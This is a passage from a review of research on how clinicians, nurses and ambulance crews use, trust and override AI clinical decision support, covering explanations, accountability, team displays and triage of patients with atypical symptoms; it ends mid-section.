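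Most participants did not mind the mismatch as long as the alert was accurate. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong. A senior doctor said that clinicians often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. Both attitudes are reasonable for an alert, which only has to get someone to the bedside, but they would be riskier for a drug dose. The same doctor said he would trust such a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

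However, every alert in the scenarios was correct, so Rahman's interviews show that clinicians can forgive a bad explanation of a good prediction, but they do not show whether clinicians would notice if both were bad. On a ward, staff have to decide how seriously to take an alert before they know whether it is right, and a strange explanation may be one of their few warning signs.

Participants also expected explanations to matter most to junior staff and people new to a tool, and less as users gained experience. This was a prediction, because none of the participants had used AI-driven decision support. It fits the experience with TREWS, whose users came to trust it without understanding the model.

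### Five things people call transparency

Clinicians who ask for transparency may want any of five things. The examples below are for a tool that recommends starting a vasopressor.

| What they want to know about | Example | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The data used | Which patients did the model learn from? | A description of the hospitals, dates and excluded patients |
| Tested accuracy | How often is it right, and do patients do better? | Validation studies and trials |
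| Suitability for this patient | Does it work for someone with kidney failure? | Stated limits, results for similar patients and the clinician's own examination |
| Reasons for this output | Why a vasopressor and not more fluid? | An explanation of the individual recommendation |
| Responsibility | Who answers for it if the patient is harmed? | The law, the hospital and its insurer |

A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. The AI Clinician learned from a database that any researcher can apply to use, but no trial had shown that its advice helped patients. An excellent explanation of a recommended dose would not have made up for the lack of trial evidence, even though doctors in the 1981 Stanford survey ranked explanation first.

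For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians worked in fields such as oncology, cardiology and gastroenterology, not intensive care. They wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it covered and whom it left out, mainly so that they could judge whether the model suited a particular patient. Mingels gives the example of INFLUENCE, a tool designed to predict whether breast cancer would return after treatment. Doctors had used it to guide the first treatment instead, and it gave inadequate recommendations.

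Clinicians were not satisfied with the usual summary of a model's accuracy, the area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. One pointed out that a model could score a respectable 0.88 and still have the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for a particular decision. Another could work out what such figures meant but not whether they were good. They found false positives and false negatives easier to interpret.

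Some of the experts wanted the software to reject patients outside its tested range, or at least to show a warning. Some clinicians objected that they should judge this themselves, since one patient of 72 may be fitter than another of 60. Both have a point, because clinicians may know how fit a patient is but don't know how the model behaves with patients outside that range.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026), a second analysis of the same 16 interviews, concludes that clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use the output and act on it within their normal work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance measures. In the first analysis, clinicians also asked about training data and accuracy, but they wanted that information to decide whether to rely on the model for a particular patient. A longer technical document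 would answer their questions without addressing that decision.

The second analysis is a new reading of old interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, its main finding fits the Australian and Bristol interviews, in which staff wanted information that would help them decide what to do next. People in all three sets of interviews also wanted a short summary with more detail on demand.

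### Who answers for the advice

Responsibility belongs on the list because clinicians often raise it along with explanations, though describing a model cannot settle who is responsible. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 staff of one National Health Service trust in the English West Midlands for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. Twenty-eight were clinicians, but most of those worked in laboratories, and only six were doctors and two nurses.

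Seventy percent of the participants said clinicians should bear primary responsibility for what happens to patients, and 57.5% said clinicians should share some of that responsibility with developers or the institution. At least 11 people must have held both views. The views are compatible, but they don't settle a question one doctor asked about wrong advice: "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" The developers had no agreed answer either. One of them wondered whether the user or the algorithm would be at fault if a system gave a patient the wrong priority.

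These staff wanted explanations partly so they could pass them on to patients. A senior doctor who could not see the logic behind an alert asked, "how do I explain that to my patient?" A laboratory scientist described software that flagged red blood cells as a possible sign of a rare anaemia but gave no reason, so staff had to investigate by hand and were unsure how far to trust it. The most common complaint about transparency was the lack of explanations for rare conditions.

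This may help to explain why clinicians keep asking for explanations they seldom seem to use. A doctor might ignore the reasons for 50 routine recommendations and still want them on record for the one that a patient, a colleague or a court asks about. If so, she needs an explanation that accurately records what the system did. A plausible list of factors from one of several conflicting methods is a weak defence. The trust's administrators had a more useful record in one respect, because they logged each recommendation and whether staff followed it, and looked into repeated errors. In the Dutch interviews, clinicians left trust and accountability largely to their institutions but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors.

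### How often prescribers opened the explanations

*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) directly measured how British prescribers used a tool that advises whether a patient can switch from antibiotics given through a drip to tablets. Switching early can benefit patients and hospitals, but doctors often put it off. Between April and August 2024, 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals judged 12 written cases each. Some saw only the standard information for a case, while others also saw the AI's advice and could consult explanations of it.

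The clinicians used the available explanations only 9% of the time. They had said in interviews that they were enthusiastic about AI if it was easy to use and backed by evidence, and they gave the software a good usability score of 72 out of 100. A general dislike of the tool therefore probably doesn't explain the low use. They also had no real patients waiting, so they would be unlikely to open more explanations on a busy ward.

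Explanations might still be useful to doctors who rarely open them, if those doctors open them when the advice is surprising. The eye-tracking results give little support to this idea, since doctors in that study did not clearly pay more attention to explanations when the advice was dangerous.

Clinicians made many of the same decisions with and without the AI, and they were able to spot and ignore incorrect advice. Where decisions differed, the tool made them less likely to switch patients to tablets, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). If half of a group of doctors would switch a patient without the tool, an effect of that size would reduce the share to about 12%. The estimate is imprecise, but even the upper end of the interval would reduce the share to a third.

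CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, a summary from the research network behind the study, links this to a culture of caution that prescribers described in the interviews. Leaving a patient on a drip feels safer than stopping it, so advice to wait supports what a hesitant doctor was already inclined to do, and she doesn't need to open an explanation before accepting it. Hospitals would want such a tool to get patients off drips sooner, but it could keep them on longer if doctors on real wards also followed its advice mainly when that advice was to wait.

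## Team decisions in trauma rooms and ambulances

A doctor who prescribes alone can ignore a tool's advice without anyone noticing, but this is much harder when the whole team can see the advice on a screen. Researchers have studied this in trauma rooms, operating rooms and ambulances, where staff may have only minutes to act and one person's decision creates work for several others.

### Who does what in a trauma room

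When an ambulance brings in a badly injured child, the hospital team has to stabilise the child, find the injuries and choose a treatment, a process called trauma resuscitation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this work at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which treats about 600 children a year in its resuscitation rooms. A senior surgical trainee and an emergency physician lead the team together. A junior surgeon examines the child and reports the findings aloud, while nurses measure vital signs and put in drips. For the worst injuries, a senior surgeon, an anaesthetist or an intensive care doctor may join the leaders.

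The team first checks the airway, breathing, circulation and mental state, then examines the child from head to toe. Team leaders typically stand at the foot of the bed, so they get much of their information by listening and can easily lose track. They may have to decide before the examination is complete whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

A doctor who alone sees a tool's recommendation for a blood transfusion can consider it without telling anyone. When the recommendation appears on a wall display, a nurse may start fetching blood before anyone has asked for it, and two leaders who disagree may let the recommendation settle the matter. If the leader decides against the transfusion, everyone in the room knows that she has overruled the software. Doctors who helped Mastrianni's team design a display still wanted the whole team to see it, so that everyone would have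 the same understanding of the patient's condition.

### What doctors wanted on the screen

The researchers first surveyed 79 surgeons and emergency physicians at the hospital, and 19 responded. Seventeen wanted the display to recommend an intervention. Fifteen wanted the probability that the patient would need it, and 15 wanted to see the patient information behind the advice. Only three wanted to know how the developers had built the model, and only three wanted to know how well it performed. The Dutch clinicians in Mingels's interviews cared much more about how a model was built and how well it performed, but they were not choosing information to read while treating a bleeding child.

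In interviews, nine emergency physicians reacted to mock-ups. Some found risk levels hard to act on. One said that "medium risk" would leave them asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?" But the physicians also wanted to be free to ignore advice they thought was wrong, and they worried about the legal consequences of doing so, especially if the hospital kept the advice in the patient's record.

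The resulting prototype is called DecAide, according to Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*. It lists the child's vital signs and relevant injuries, highlights what is abnormal and uses colour to show what is changing. One version shows only this information, while the other adds a risk estimate and a recommendation for or against blood transfusion and brain surgery.

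### Summary versus recommendation

Mastrianni and her co-authors tested both versions online with 35 providers from six American health systems. Twenty worked in surgery, most of them still in training, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Each worked alone through 12 cases drawn from real resuscitations. In each case, a voice read out the ambulance report and the examination findings for about 90 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after it finished to choose the interventions the child needed. They saw three kinds of screen:

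1. No AI, in three cases. Participants heard the report and saw a vital signs monitor.
2. A summary, in three cases. DecAide also filled in the findings as the voice reported them.
3. A summary and a recommendation, in six cases. The display was the same, but the risk estimates and recommendations appeared once the voice had finished.

The researchers wrote the display's 12 recommendations instead of using a working AI, and made nine of them correct. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

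They had also picked cases in which the need for a blood transfusion or brain surgery was borderline, so the correct answers were debatable. For transfusion, the correct answer was the one two physicians agreed on after reading the child's chart. For brain surgery, it was whether the child had an operation, which is not quite the same as whether the child needed one.

The table combines overall results from Drexel University with the paper's figures for answers that participants settled on before and after the voice finished. The decision counts exclude one participant who had technical problems.

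| Screen | Decisions | Correct overall | Correct if settled during the report | Correct if settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 204 | 55.8% | 56% | 55% |
| Summary | 204 | 56.3% | 55% | 65% |
| Summary and recommendation | 408 | 64.4% | 64% | 68% |

With the summary and recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone made no clear difference, adding about one correct decision in 204 in the raw figures. The direct comparison between the two versions of DecAide was also inconclusive, so the experiment did not establish that adding recommendations to a summary helps. Participants took about the same time to decide with all three screens.

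### How much the recommendations helped

The recommendations may have helped less than the overall result suggests. Most participants had already made up their minds by the time the recommendations appeared, and in 134 of the 408 decisions they had moved on to the next case without seeing any advice. Among answers settled while the voice was still talking, 64% were correct in the recommendation condition, compared with 55% in the summary condition, even though the two screens had worked in the same way up to that point.

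A small part of this gap comes from how the researchers grouped the answers. If a participant corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation, the answer no longer counted as settled early, which makes the remaining early answers look better. This effect is small because participants made only 16 such corrections. The rest of the gap could be chance, or participants may have listened more carefully when they expected the software to check them. The researchers also found no clear difference in accuracy between decisions with correct and incorrect recommendations, which is odd if the recommendations themselves helped.

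Participants would have done better to wait for every recommendation and follow it, which would have made them right 75% of the time. In 51 decisions, they chose a wrong answer before a correct recommendation appeared and then kept their answer. But they had no way of knowing that the tool was better than they were on these cases, and a real system might not be. Incorrect recommendations rarely did visible harm, as participants switched to a wrong answer only twice after seeing an incorrect recommendation. Experiments designed to measure over-reliance are a better guide to that risk.

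Showing the advice earlier would reach more people, but the software would have less information and might direct the team to the wrong problem. In about half of the decisions, participants chose their first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first hospital vital signs, before the examination findings, so a tool that waits for those findings will often be too late. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that software could instead show the team how long a missing result will take and how likely it is to change the decision.

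### Overruling a screen that everyone can see

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, mostly to check a decision they had already made. An emergency physician found even wrong advice useful because "it forces me to stop and think", but a senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" to be second-guessed. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations. Several thought the advice lacked nuance, and others did not trust it because it could be wrong and came with no information about how the developers had trained the system.

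The researchers had left that information out on purpose, so the experiment may have made participants more distrustful than they would be of a real product. Doctors may want to know about training data beforehand but not read about it during an emergency, which could explain why hardly anyone in the earlier survey wanted details of the model on the display. Similarly, the senior surgeon said he or she trusted colleagues' advice because he or she knew how they had trained.

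Some participants feared that openly going against the advice might cost them their colleagues' trust or get them into legal trouble. A leader who declines a recommended transfusion for a child may be right, but if the child then dies, the team will remember the recommendation, and a lawyer can find it if it is in the hospital's records. A surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI than a senior doctor would be, because the trainee assumed its developers had trained it on the best standard of care. Another trainee thought that overruling it would be hard but possible, since doctors already disagree with test results.

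The leader still gives the order, but fear of losing her colleagues' trust could lead her to accept advice she doubts. Mastrianni's team argues that such tools can therefore reduce doctors' authority while leaving them with all of the responsibility, and recommends that hospitals set out who is responsible before introducing them. But the participants worked alone at a computer, so the experiment could not test whether colleagues do lose trust in a leader who overrules the software. A leader who briefly explains why she disagrees might not lose any trust.

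The summary caused much less concern, and one trainee called it "pretty objective". That may be too generous, because DecAide showed whether the findings collected so far were normal but did not flag important ones that nobody had collected. A screen of normal findings could therefore mean either that the child was stable or that the team had not checked everything. The researchers suggest also listing the missing findings.

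A companion study, *Beyond Decision Making* (Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues, 2025), examined real teams through videos of 12 trauma resuscitations in children and a reanalysis of 27 interviews with trauma staff. It used actor-network theory, which treats both people and objects as able to influence what happens, and identified ways that agency (roughly, the power to shape what the team does) shifts within a team during an emergency. On this view, the leader's control was never complete, and a new screen would add to existing influences. The study also compares AI advice with the arrival of clinical practice guidelines, and suggests that AI may likewise change how doctors train and what they notice in a patient.

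### A shared screen in the operating room

The best evidence on teamwork comes from an experiment by researchers in Würzburg, Germany. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (2025), Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues studied 14 teams, each with an anaesthetist and a nurse, in a simulated operating room. The patient, a computer-controlled mannequin, developed malignant hyperthermia, a rare reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs, including common anaesthetic gases, in people with a particular genetic defect. It can become life-threatening within minutes, but the early signs, such as a rise in exhaled carbon dioxide, fit many other problems. The team has to stop the gas and give the drug dantrolene.

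Seven of the teams had a touchscreen called Cassandra above the patient. As with ATTENDING, the clinicians had to propose something first. They entered the diagnosis they suspected, and Cassandra displayed it alongside the six most likely alternatives. Each diagnosis had a row of boxes for its signs, green if the sign was present and grey if it was absent. Blue boxes marked signs the team had to check itself. A researcher in the next room updated the display by hand to imitate a working system.

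In the teams without Cassandra, the anaesthetist often phoned a senior doctor, and the nurse could hear only one side of the call. These calls rarely changed anything, because the anaesthetist had usually already settled on a diagnosis and was explaining it. In the teams with Cassandra, the nurse and anaesthetist worked through the signs together. Nurses typed in diagnoses, read out signs and gave their own opinions. One nurse persuaded a hesitant anaesthetist by counting the green boxes for malignant hyperthermia and comparing them with those for the other diagnoses. A ward nurse had imagined using CONCERN's red circle in much the same way.

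The anaesthetists still led the teams, but the nurses found the work easier. Nurses with Cassandra rated their workload at an average of 7.7 on a standard scale, compared with 10.7 for those without it. The anaesthetists' ratings differed less, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

Cassandra did not make diagnosis faster. Teams took an average of 545 seconds to order dantrolene with it and 519 seconds without it, a difference too small to mean anything with seven teams in each group. All the teams with Cassandra ordered a blood gas test, which makes the diagnosis more reliable, while some of the others did not. But the teams with Cassandra were slower to take the first protective steps, such as turning off the anaesthetic gas. Wolf and colleagues think the screen may have kept their attention on getting the diagnosis right. The delay is a serious drawback, because switching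 to a different anaesthetic on suspicion alone does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

Teams with Cassandra also called the senior doctor later. That made little difference here, since the earlier calls had mostly been one-sided, but in another crisis the senior doctor might have spotted a mistake.

The experiment covered a single emergency, and the screen supported the correct diagnosis. If most of the green boxes had belonged to the wrong diagnosis, the nurse's argument might have been just as persuasive. The Würzburg teams provide some evidence that a shared screen can make it easier for a junior member of the team to speak up, but no evidence about whether it could also make it harder for anyone to disagree with what it shows.

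Shared displays may also reduce mistakes. Wolf's team cites a randomised trial in which a large screen showing the patient's details, vital signs and prompts for action reduced errors during trauma resuscitation.

### What ambulance crews think of AI

Ambulance crews are smaller than trauma teams and have less equipment. In the United States, most crew members are paramedics or emergency medical technicians (EMTs), who have less training than paramedics. Both follow written protocols and can phone a doctor for advice. Typically, one partner examines and treats the patient while the other talks to the family.

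In 2024 and 2025, researchers held design workshops and evaluations with 26 American ambulance staff and published the results in 2026. Sixteen of the participants also answered a questionnaire.

| View | Number out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Wanted to know how the AI had reached its advice | 13 |
| Agreed that AI should be only a secondary aid and not a primary decision-maker | 12 |
| Worried about relying on it too much | 12 |
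| Would trust AI in time-critical decisions | 7 |

The item about a secondary aid directly addresses the supporting role, which the AMA's published results do not cover. But people tend to agree with questionnaire statements, particularly ones that sound responsible, and the researchers included no opposite statement, such as "AI should make some decisions by itself", to reveal this tendency. The true level of support may therefore be lower than 12 in 16. The sample is also very small, and ten of the 26 participants are missing from it.

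At least three people must have both wanted AI to be only a secondary aid and been willing to trust it in time-critical decisions. These views are compatible. For example, a paramedic can trust a second opinion on a drug dose and still want to decide whether to give the drug.

The participants had seen mock-ups rather than a working tool, and the answers of paramedics and technicians can't be assumed to apply to nurses or doctors. Ambulance staff already follow protocols that others wrote, which might make them more willing to accept instructions from software, or more protective of the decisions still left to their judgement.

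*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the reasons behind such views, based on a larger set of interviews with 25 American ambulance clinicians in June and July 2025. Nineteen raised concerns about AI's accuracy or invented facts, and 15 about extra mental load or disruption to their work. Eleven feared losing autonomy, nine mentioned over-reliance and fading skills, and nine asked who would be liable. One paramedic said that AI would take the thinking out of the job and leave crews as "bodies that move other bodies around".

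Several concerns come from crews' working conditions. Nineteen of the 25 said information gets distorted on its way from the caller through the dispatcher to the ambulance. One EMT had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Software that relied on the dispatcher's notes would start with the same mistakes. Seven also worried about lost connections and other failures, and an EMT predicted that a crew whose tool failed in the field would never take it on another call.

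Crews also have to agree quickly, sometimes before they have all seen the patient. A paramedic at a remote scene wanted a helicopter for a critically ill patient, but a colleague who was still on the way said no. The two could only communicate through someone else. Letting both of them see the patient's vital signs might settle such an argument, while a bare recommendation to send the helicopter might only give them something else to disagree about.

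### Constant listening and spoken questions

The workshop participants particularly resisted two designs, one that listened constantly and one that required them to ask it questions aloud in front of patients. Both objections are understandable. A microphone that is always on picks up private medical details and whatever crew members say to each other under stress. When a paramedic asks a machine what dose to give, a frightened patient learns that the paramedic is unsure.

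Thirteen of the people Hou's team interviewed were unsure how AI systems would handle sensitive patient data and comply with privacy law, and two feared that managers would use AI to monitor them. An EMT did not want to stare at a phone and type in symptoms while talking to a patient. Speaking to the tool would avoid this, but the patient would hear the question.

Yet interviewees also suggested tools that depend on listening. One idea was to transcribe what crews, patients and radio operators say throughout a call, so that nothing gets lost when the hospital takes over. Other ideas were to record the time of each treatment, track the steps in a protocol, calculate doses, check a drug before the crew gives it, and draft the report afterwards. Many of these tools would record or check information and leave the decisions to the crew, though some suggestions included help with diagnosis.

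However, the interviewers had asked people to imagine a 100% accurate AI, which removes the most common worry about it. The question was probably good for collecting ideas, but it makes the list a poor guide to what crews would accept. It may also explain part of the difference from the workshops, since it is easy to want a perfect record of a call before seeing the microphone that would record it.

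Hou and colleagues recommend that AI act as a consultant to the crew, not an authority. They say it should explain its clinical reasons, let staff override it, and show trends in vital signs to the whole team instead of alerting people one by one. They propose that it collect data silently during a cardiac arrest or major trauma, without requiring any input from staff. This would protect the crew's attention when they are busiest, but they would also go without advice when a missed step could do the most harm.

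They also favour spoken output, because nearly all the equipment in an ambulance already occupies the crew's eyes and hands. Spoken answers have much the same problem as spoken questions, because the patient can hear them too. An earpiece would keep the advice private, but the other crew member wouldn't hear it.

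## Triage and patients with atypical symptoms

A patient's first complaint can point to the wrong disease. This happened to the ambulance crews who answered calls about abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest, and it also happens in hospitals and clinics. Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency, which a nurse usually does within minutes. Many triage tools start from the patient's main complaint. This worries clinicians when a patient has atypical symptoms, meaning symptoms that differ from a disease's usual pattern, as in a heart attack without chest pain.

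### Starting from the main complaint

*How triage nurses generate initial hypotheses during the first patient encounter* (Noiré, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that triage should ideally take two to five minutes. On the four-level Swiss scale the nurses used, a patient at level 1 needs a doctor at once, one at level 2 within 20 minutes and one at level 3 within two hours. The researchers fitted ten nurses with head cameras and then reviewed the recordings with them. Eight nurses had formed a first idea of the problem before taking a full history or measuring vital signs, based on the main complaint, the patient's face and when the symptoms had started. The other two had patients who arrived with a diagnosis from their own doctor.

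Nurses also start from the complaint, but a nurse who sees that a patient looks grey can change her questions, while software can use only what someone enters. Some tools also limit which complaints a user can choose. The self-triage app tested in *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (Önler, Serin and Caglar, 2026) covers 11 predefined complaints.

A 74-year-old woman with diabetes who is having a heart attack might feel sick and exhausted and have an ache in her jaw. If she or the nurse selects "vomiting", the software's questions may cover food, diarrhoea and fluids but never her heart. She can then answer every question correctly and still get the wrong urgency level. Critics of stored disease profiles warned about this kind of variation in symptoms in 1987.

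Between 20% and 30% of people with heart attacks have atypical symptoms, which are more common in elderly, female and diabetic patients, according to *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2024). *Gender disparities in coronary artery disease* (2025) cites an analysis of over a million patients with heart attacks or closely related emergencies. The analysis found that women's odds of having chest pain were about a third lower than men's, and their odds of nausea, breathlessness or jaw pain were higher.

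### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In a hypothetical example, a triage tool assesses 1,000 people having heart attacks, 200 of whom have atypical symptoms. It catches 95% of the typical cases and 60% of the atypical ones.

| | Typical | Atypical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Missed | 40 | 80 | 120 |

The tool catches 88% of heart attacks overall, but patients with atypical symptoms make up a fifth of the cases and two-thirds of the misses. A tool that caught 88% in both groups would have the same overall figure but miss 24 patients with atypical symptoms instead of 80.

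The overall figure can also change when the software is no better or worse at catching atypical cases. If the maker raised the share of typical cases caught from 95% to 99%, the overall figure would rise to 91%, but the same 80 people would still go home or wait too long. If a hospital with many elderly patients had 40% atypical cases, the overall figure would drop to 81% with the same software.

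A nurse will suspect a heart attack in a patient with crushing chest pain even without the tool. She needs help most with patients who have atypical symptoms, such as a woman with an aching jaw. The tool is right only 60% of the time for these patients, which the 88% figure does not show. Raising the 60% would cause more false alarms, as with sepsis warnings, because nausea and tiredness are so common.

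Wallace and his co-authors entered the details of 100 consecutive heart attack patients into symptom checkers, apps and websites that suggest to patients what they may have and how soon to seek help. The seven that gave triage advice recommended urgent treatment for an average of 83% of the patients. The average was 88% for the 84 patients with typical symptoms, 53% for the 16 with atypical symptoms, and 34% for the five women in the atypical group. The public uses these tools rather than nurses, and the exact percentages are uncertain because so few patients had atypical symptoms, but a gap of 35 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

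Studies can also leave out atypical patients altogether. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026) followed 280 people who had phoned a Dutch out-of-hours service about chest pain. The service's protocol rated as urgent all 13 callers who turned out to have a heart attack or a closely related condition, partly because it rated 82.5% of all callers as urgent. Someone whose heart attack felt like indigestion would have gone through a different protocol, so this result does not cover them. The same limit applies to the reassuring finding in *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* (2025) that Dutch services gave women and men with chest pain similar urgency levels.

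### Recent tests of triage tools

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 separately measure how well triage tools perform on patients with atypical symptoms. Most give an overall rate of under-triage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than they are. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) reports rates from 2% to 17.2% across the studies it covers.

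*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (2025) is a little more relevant to atypical symptoms. It covers English telephone triage in which staff work with software. Emergency departments later put 3,003 of the callers in their most urgent groups, and 16.4% of those had potentially been under-triaged on the phone. The most common complaints among them were fever, cough and abdominal pain. These aren't necessarily atypical symptoms, since a cough, for example, is typical of pneumonia.

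An older Japanese study reports results separately for patients with atypical presentations, though for diagnosis rather than urgency. In *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* (2024), an AI symptom checker listed the correct diagnosis in its top ten for 45% of 381 patients who were later admitted to hospital. The figure was below 30% for those with atypical presentations, and accuracy did not clearly improve over three years.

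Language models can read a whole conversation instead of a ticked box. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six of them on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The models gave an urgency level after the opening exchange about the main complaint, and again as more of the conversation appeared, but their answers generally got no better. Deleting the opening exchange changed the results at every later stage, whereas deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference.

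The models found warning signs in the later part of the conversation but did not use them. When asked to list these signs, two of the models agreed on an average of nearly four per patient in the most urgent group. Three clinicians who read 50 of the same conversations had agreement scores of 0.89 to 0.94 with the recorded urgency, compared with 0.30 for the best model, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

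The study did not directly test atypical patients, and a language model generated most of the conversations, including the 50 that the clinicians read. Newer models may also do better. Still, a tool that settles on an answer after the first complaint is likely to fail the woman with the aching jaw, who may mention her important symptoms later.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) describes a tool for patients that rated one test case at level 3 when it belonged at the most urgent of five levels. The tool listed meningitis as a possible diagnosis in 14 of 20 runs, but it asked about a stiff neck, a warning sign of meningitis, in only 2.

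### What Swedish staff read and what they skipped

*Integrating AI-based triage in primary care* (Larsson, Siira and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of working with an AI triage tool. It draws on interviews with 14 staff in two Swedish primary care settings between March and May 2023: eight physicians, three nurses, two psychologists and one social worker. They had used the tool for two years on average.

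Patients fill in an online questionnaire and describe their problem in their own words. The software produces a report, an urgency rating and a list of possible diagnoses, using a model of how likely symptoms and diseases are to occur together. A member of staff contacts the patient and makes the final decision, so the software has a supporting role.

Staff often just glanced at the report. They were most interested in the patient's own description and tended to build the consultation on it. The company had added this description to the tool on their recommendation. They sometimes found the list of diagnoses overwhelming or irrelevant. One GP said the suggestions could make things easier, but "I don't rely on it".

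The output clashed with their judgement in several ways. The same GP described patients who have physical symptoms but no medical diagnosis, because "it's about something else". The software kept asking them questions meant to identify a disease, and they got tired of answering questions unrelated to their problem. Some staff didn't trust the software to send patients to the right profession, and some professional groups saw no use for the urgency rating. Others thought the software was too cautious, because it tended to send people with mild or unclear symptoms to in-person appointments.

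That last complaint is hard to reconcile with the worry about missed patients. Patients with atypical heart attacks have unclear symptoms, so a tool that calls in fewer people with unclear symptoms will also miss more of these heart attacks.

Reading the patient's words first is sensible, because the report, the rating and the list all came from the patient's answers, and some patients had told staff that the questions were hard to understand. But nobody in the study checked whether the lists were wrong, and Larsson and her co-authors suggest that staff may partly have been defending the idea that their profession is irreplaceable. Free text also fails when the patient writes little. A nurse described parents who wrote that their child had spots or a fever "and no more", and patients with limited Swedish who just asked to speak English.

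The tool sometimes revealed serious problems that staff were not ready for. One patient answered yes to a question about suicidal thoughts, and the psychologist who read the answer knew of no routine for handling it and had to phone a manager.

### Unlikely diagnoses in a Canadian emergency department

The Swedish staff could use or ignore a list of diagnoses while planning a consultation, whereas emergency physicians in Hamilton, Ontario, received theirs while assessing 12 to 15 patients an hour. In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* (Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues, 2022), a researcher typed the triage nurse's notes into Isabel, a commercial program that suggests diagnoses and flags the life-threatening ones. The physician saw the list before seeing the patient. Thirteen physicians tried this for the last hour of a shift, one of them twice, which led to 14 interviews.

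Nine of the 13 physicians judged the program by whether its suggestions looked plausible. One complained that it had suggested intestinal ischaemia (a loss of blood supply to the gut) for a 25-year-old with abdominal pain, which the physician thought a glance at the patient would rule out. The suggestions looked least plausible when patients described their symptoms poorly, had a vague or misleading complaint, or did not mention an important past illness. The physicians did not always realise that the program's only input was the nurse's brief note.

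Judging a list by how plausible it looks works against patients with atypical symptoms. As with CONCERN's surprising scores, the most useful suggestions differ from what the doctor already thinks. But the physicians have a point, since a list full of unlikely possibilities takes time and encourages needless tests.

The physicians disagreed about when they wanted to see the list, though both sides said they wanted to avoid bias. Some feared that seeing it first would fix their minds on the wrong diagnosis, while others thought it would stop them from fixating on their own diagnosis. All 13 found it hard to imagine making a mistake that the program would correct, though many could picture it helping trainees or less experienced colleagues. They all opposed putting the list in the patient's record because, like the trauma doctors, they worried about legal consequences.

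The trial lasted only one hour, so at that pace each physician saw perhaps 15 lists and may not have seen any patient whose diagnosis they would otherwise have missed.

### Vague problems and symptom lists

Nurses who triage by telephone have even less information. For *How registered nurses at the emergency medical communication centre assess patients*, Krogh, Johansen and Østensen (2025) interviewed 12 nurses at four Norwegian centres. All of them found vague and complex problems especially hard. One described taking 20 calls about classic flu symptoms and having to pick out the caller with sepsis.

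The nurses valued their decision support tools as a reminder and a check on quality. But the tools needed a clear symptom to start from and did not capture complicated cases. "I have to use everything I've got", one nurse said. Another, much like the Swedish staff, had found that the tool led to far too many people being called in urgently. Krogh and colleagues also cite earlier studies, one of them Swedish, in which nurses felt that such tools reduced a patient's problem to symptoms and hid the whole picture.

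A fixed list also has advantages. A confused or drunk patient with a dangerous pulse gets the same rating as anyone else with that pulse, regardless of the nurse's impression of them. One Norwegian nurse felt more "in the clear" if she had followed the system. That is understandable, since she seldom learns what happened to her callers, but the feeling could also lead nurses to accept ratings they doubt.

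Nurses in hospital triage have been more positive. Bişkin Çetin and Cebeci (2024), in *Nurses' experiences of using a computer‐based triage decision support system*, interviewed 14 nurses who used such a system in a university hospital's emergency department. The nurses said it helped when they were torn between two decisions and left them free to use their own judgement. They complained that it took too many clicks and that the algorithm lacked some clinical descriptions, which left them with no suitable entry for some patients.

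Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 triage nurses in Shanghai for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Ten of the nurses had used AI triage. Some nurses doubted that it could classify complex cases accurately, and one wanted it to follow up a patient's first answers with more specific questions. Users could change its rating when they disagreed based on their experience, but they had no clear rules on how far they could depart from it or who would be responsible afterwards.

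### Overriding the software, openly or not

English nurses had worked around the same problem in two ways years earlier. Dowding, Mitchell, Randell and colleagues (2009) observed 115 consultations at four sites and interviewed 55 nurses for *Nurses' use of computerised clinical decision support systems*.

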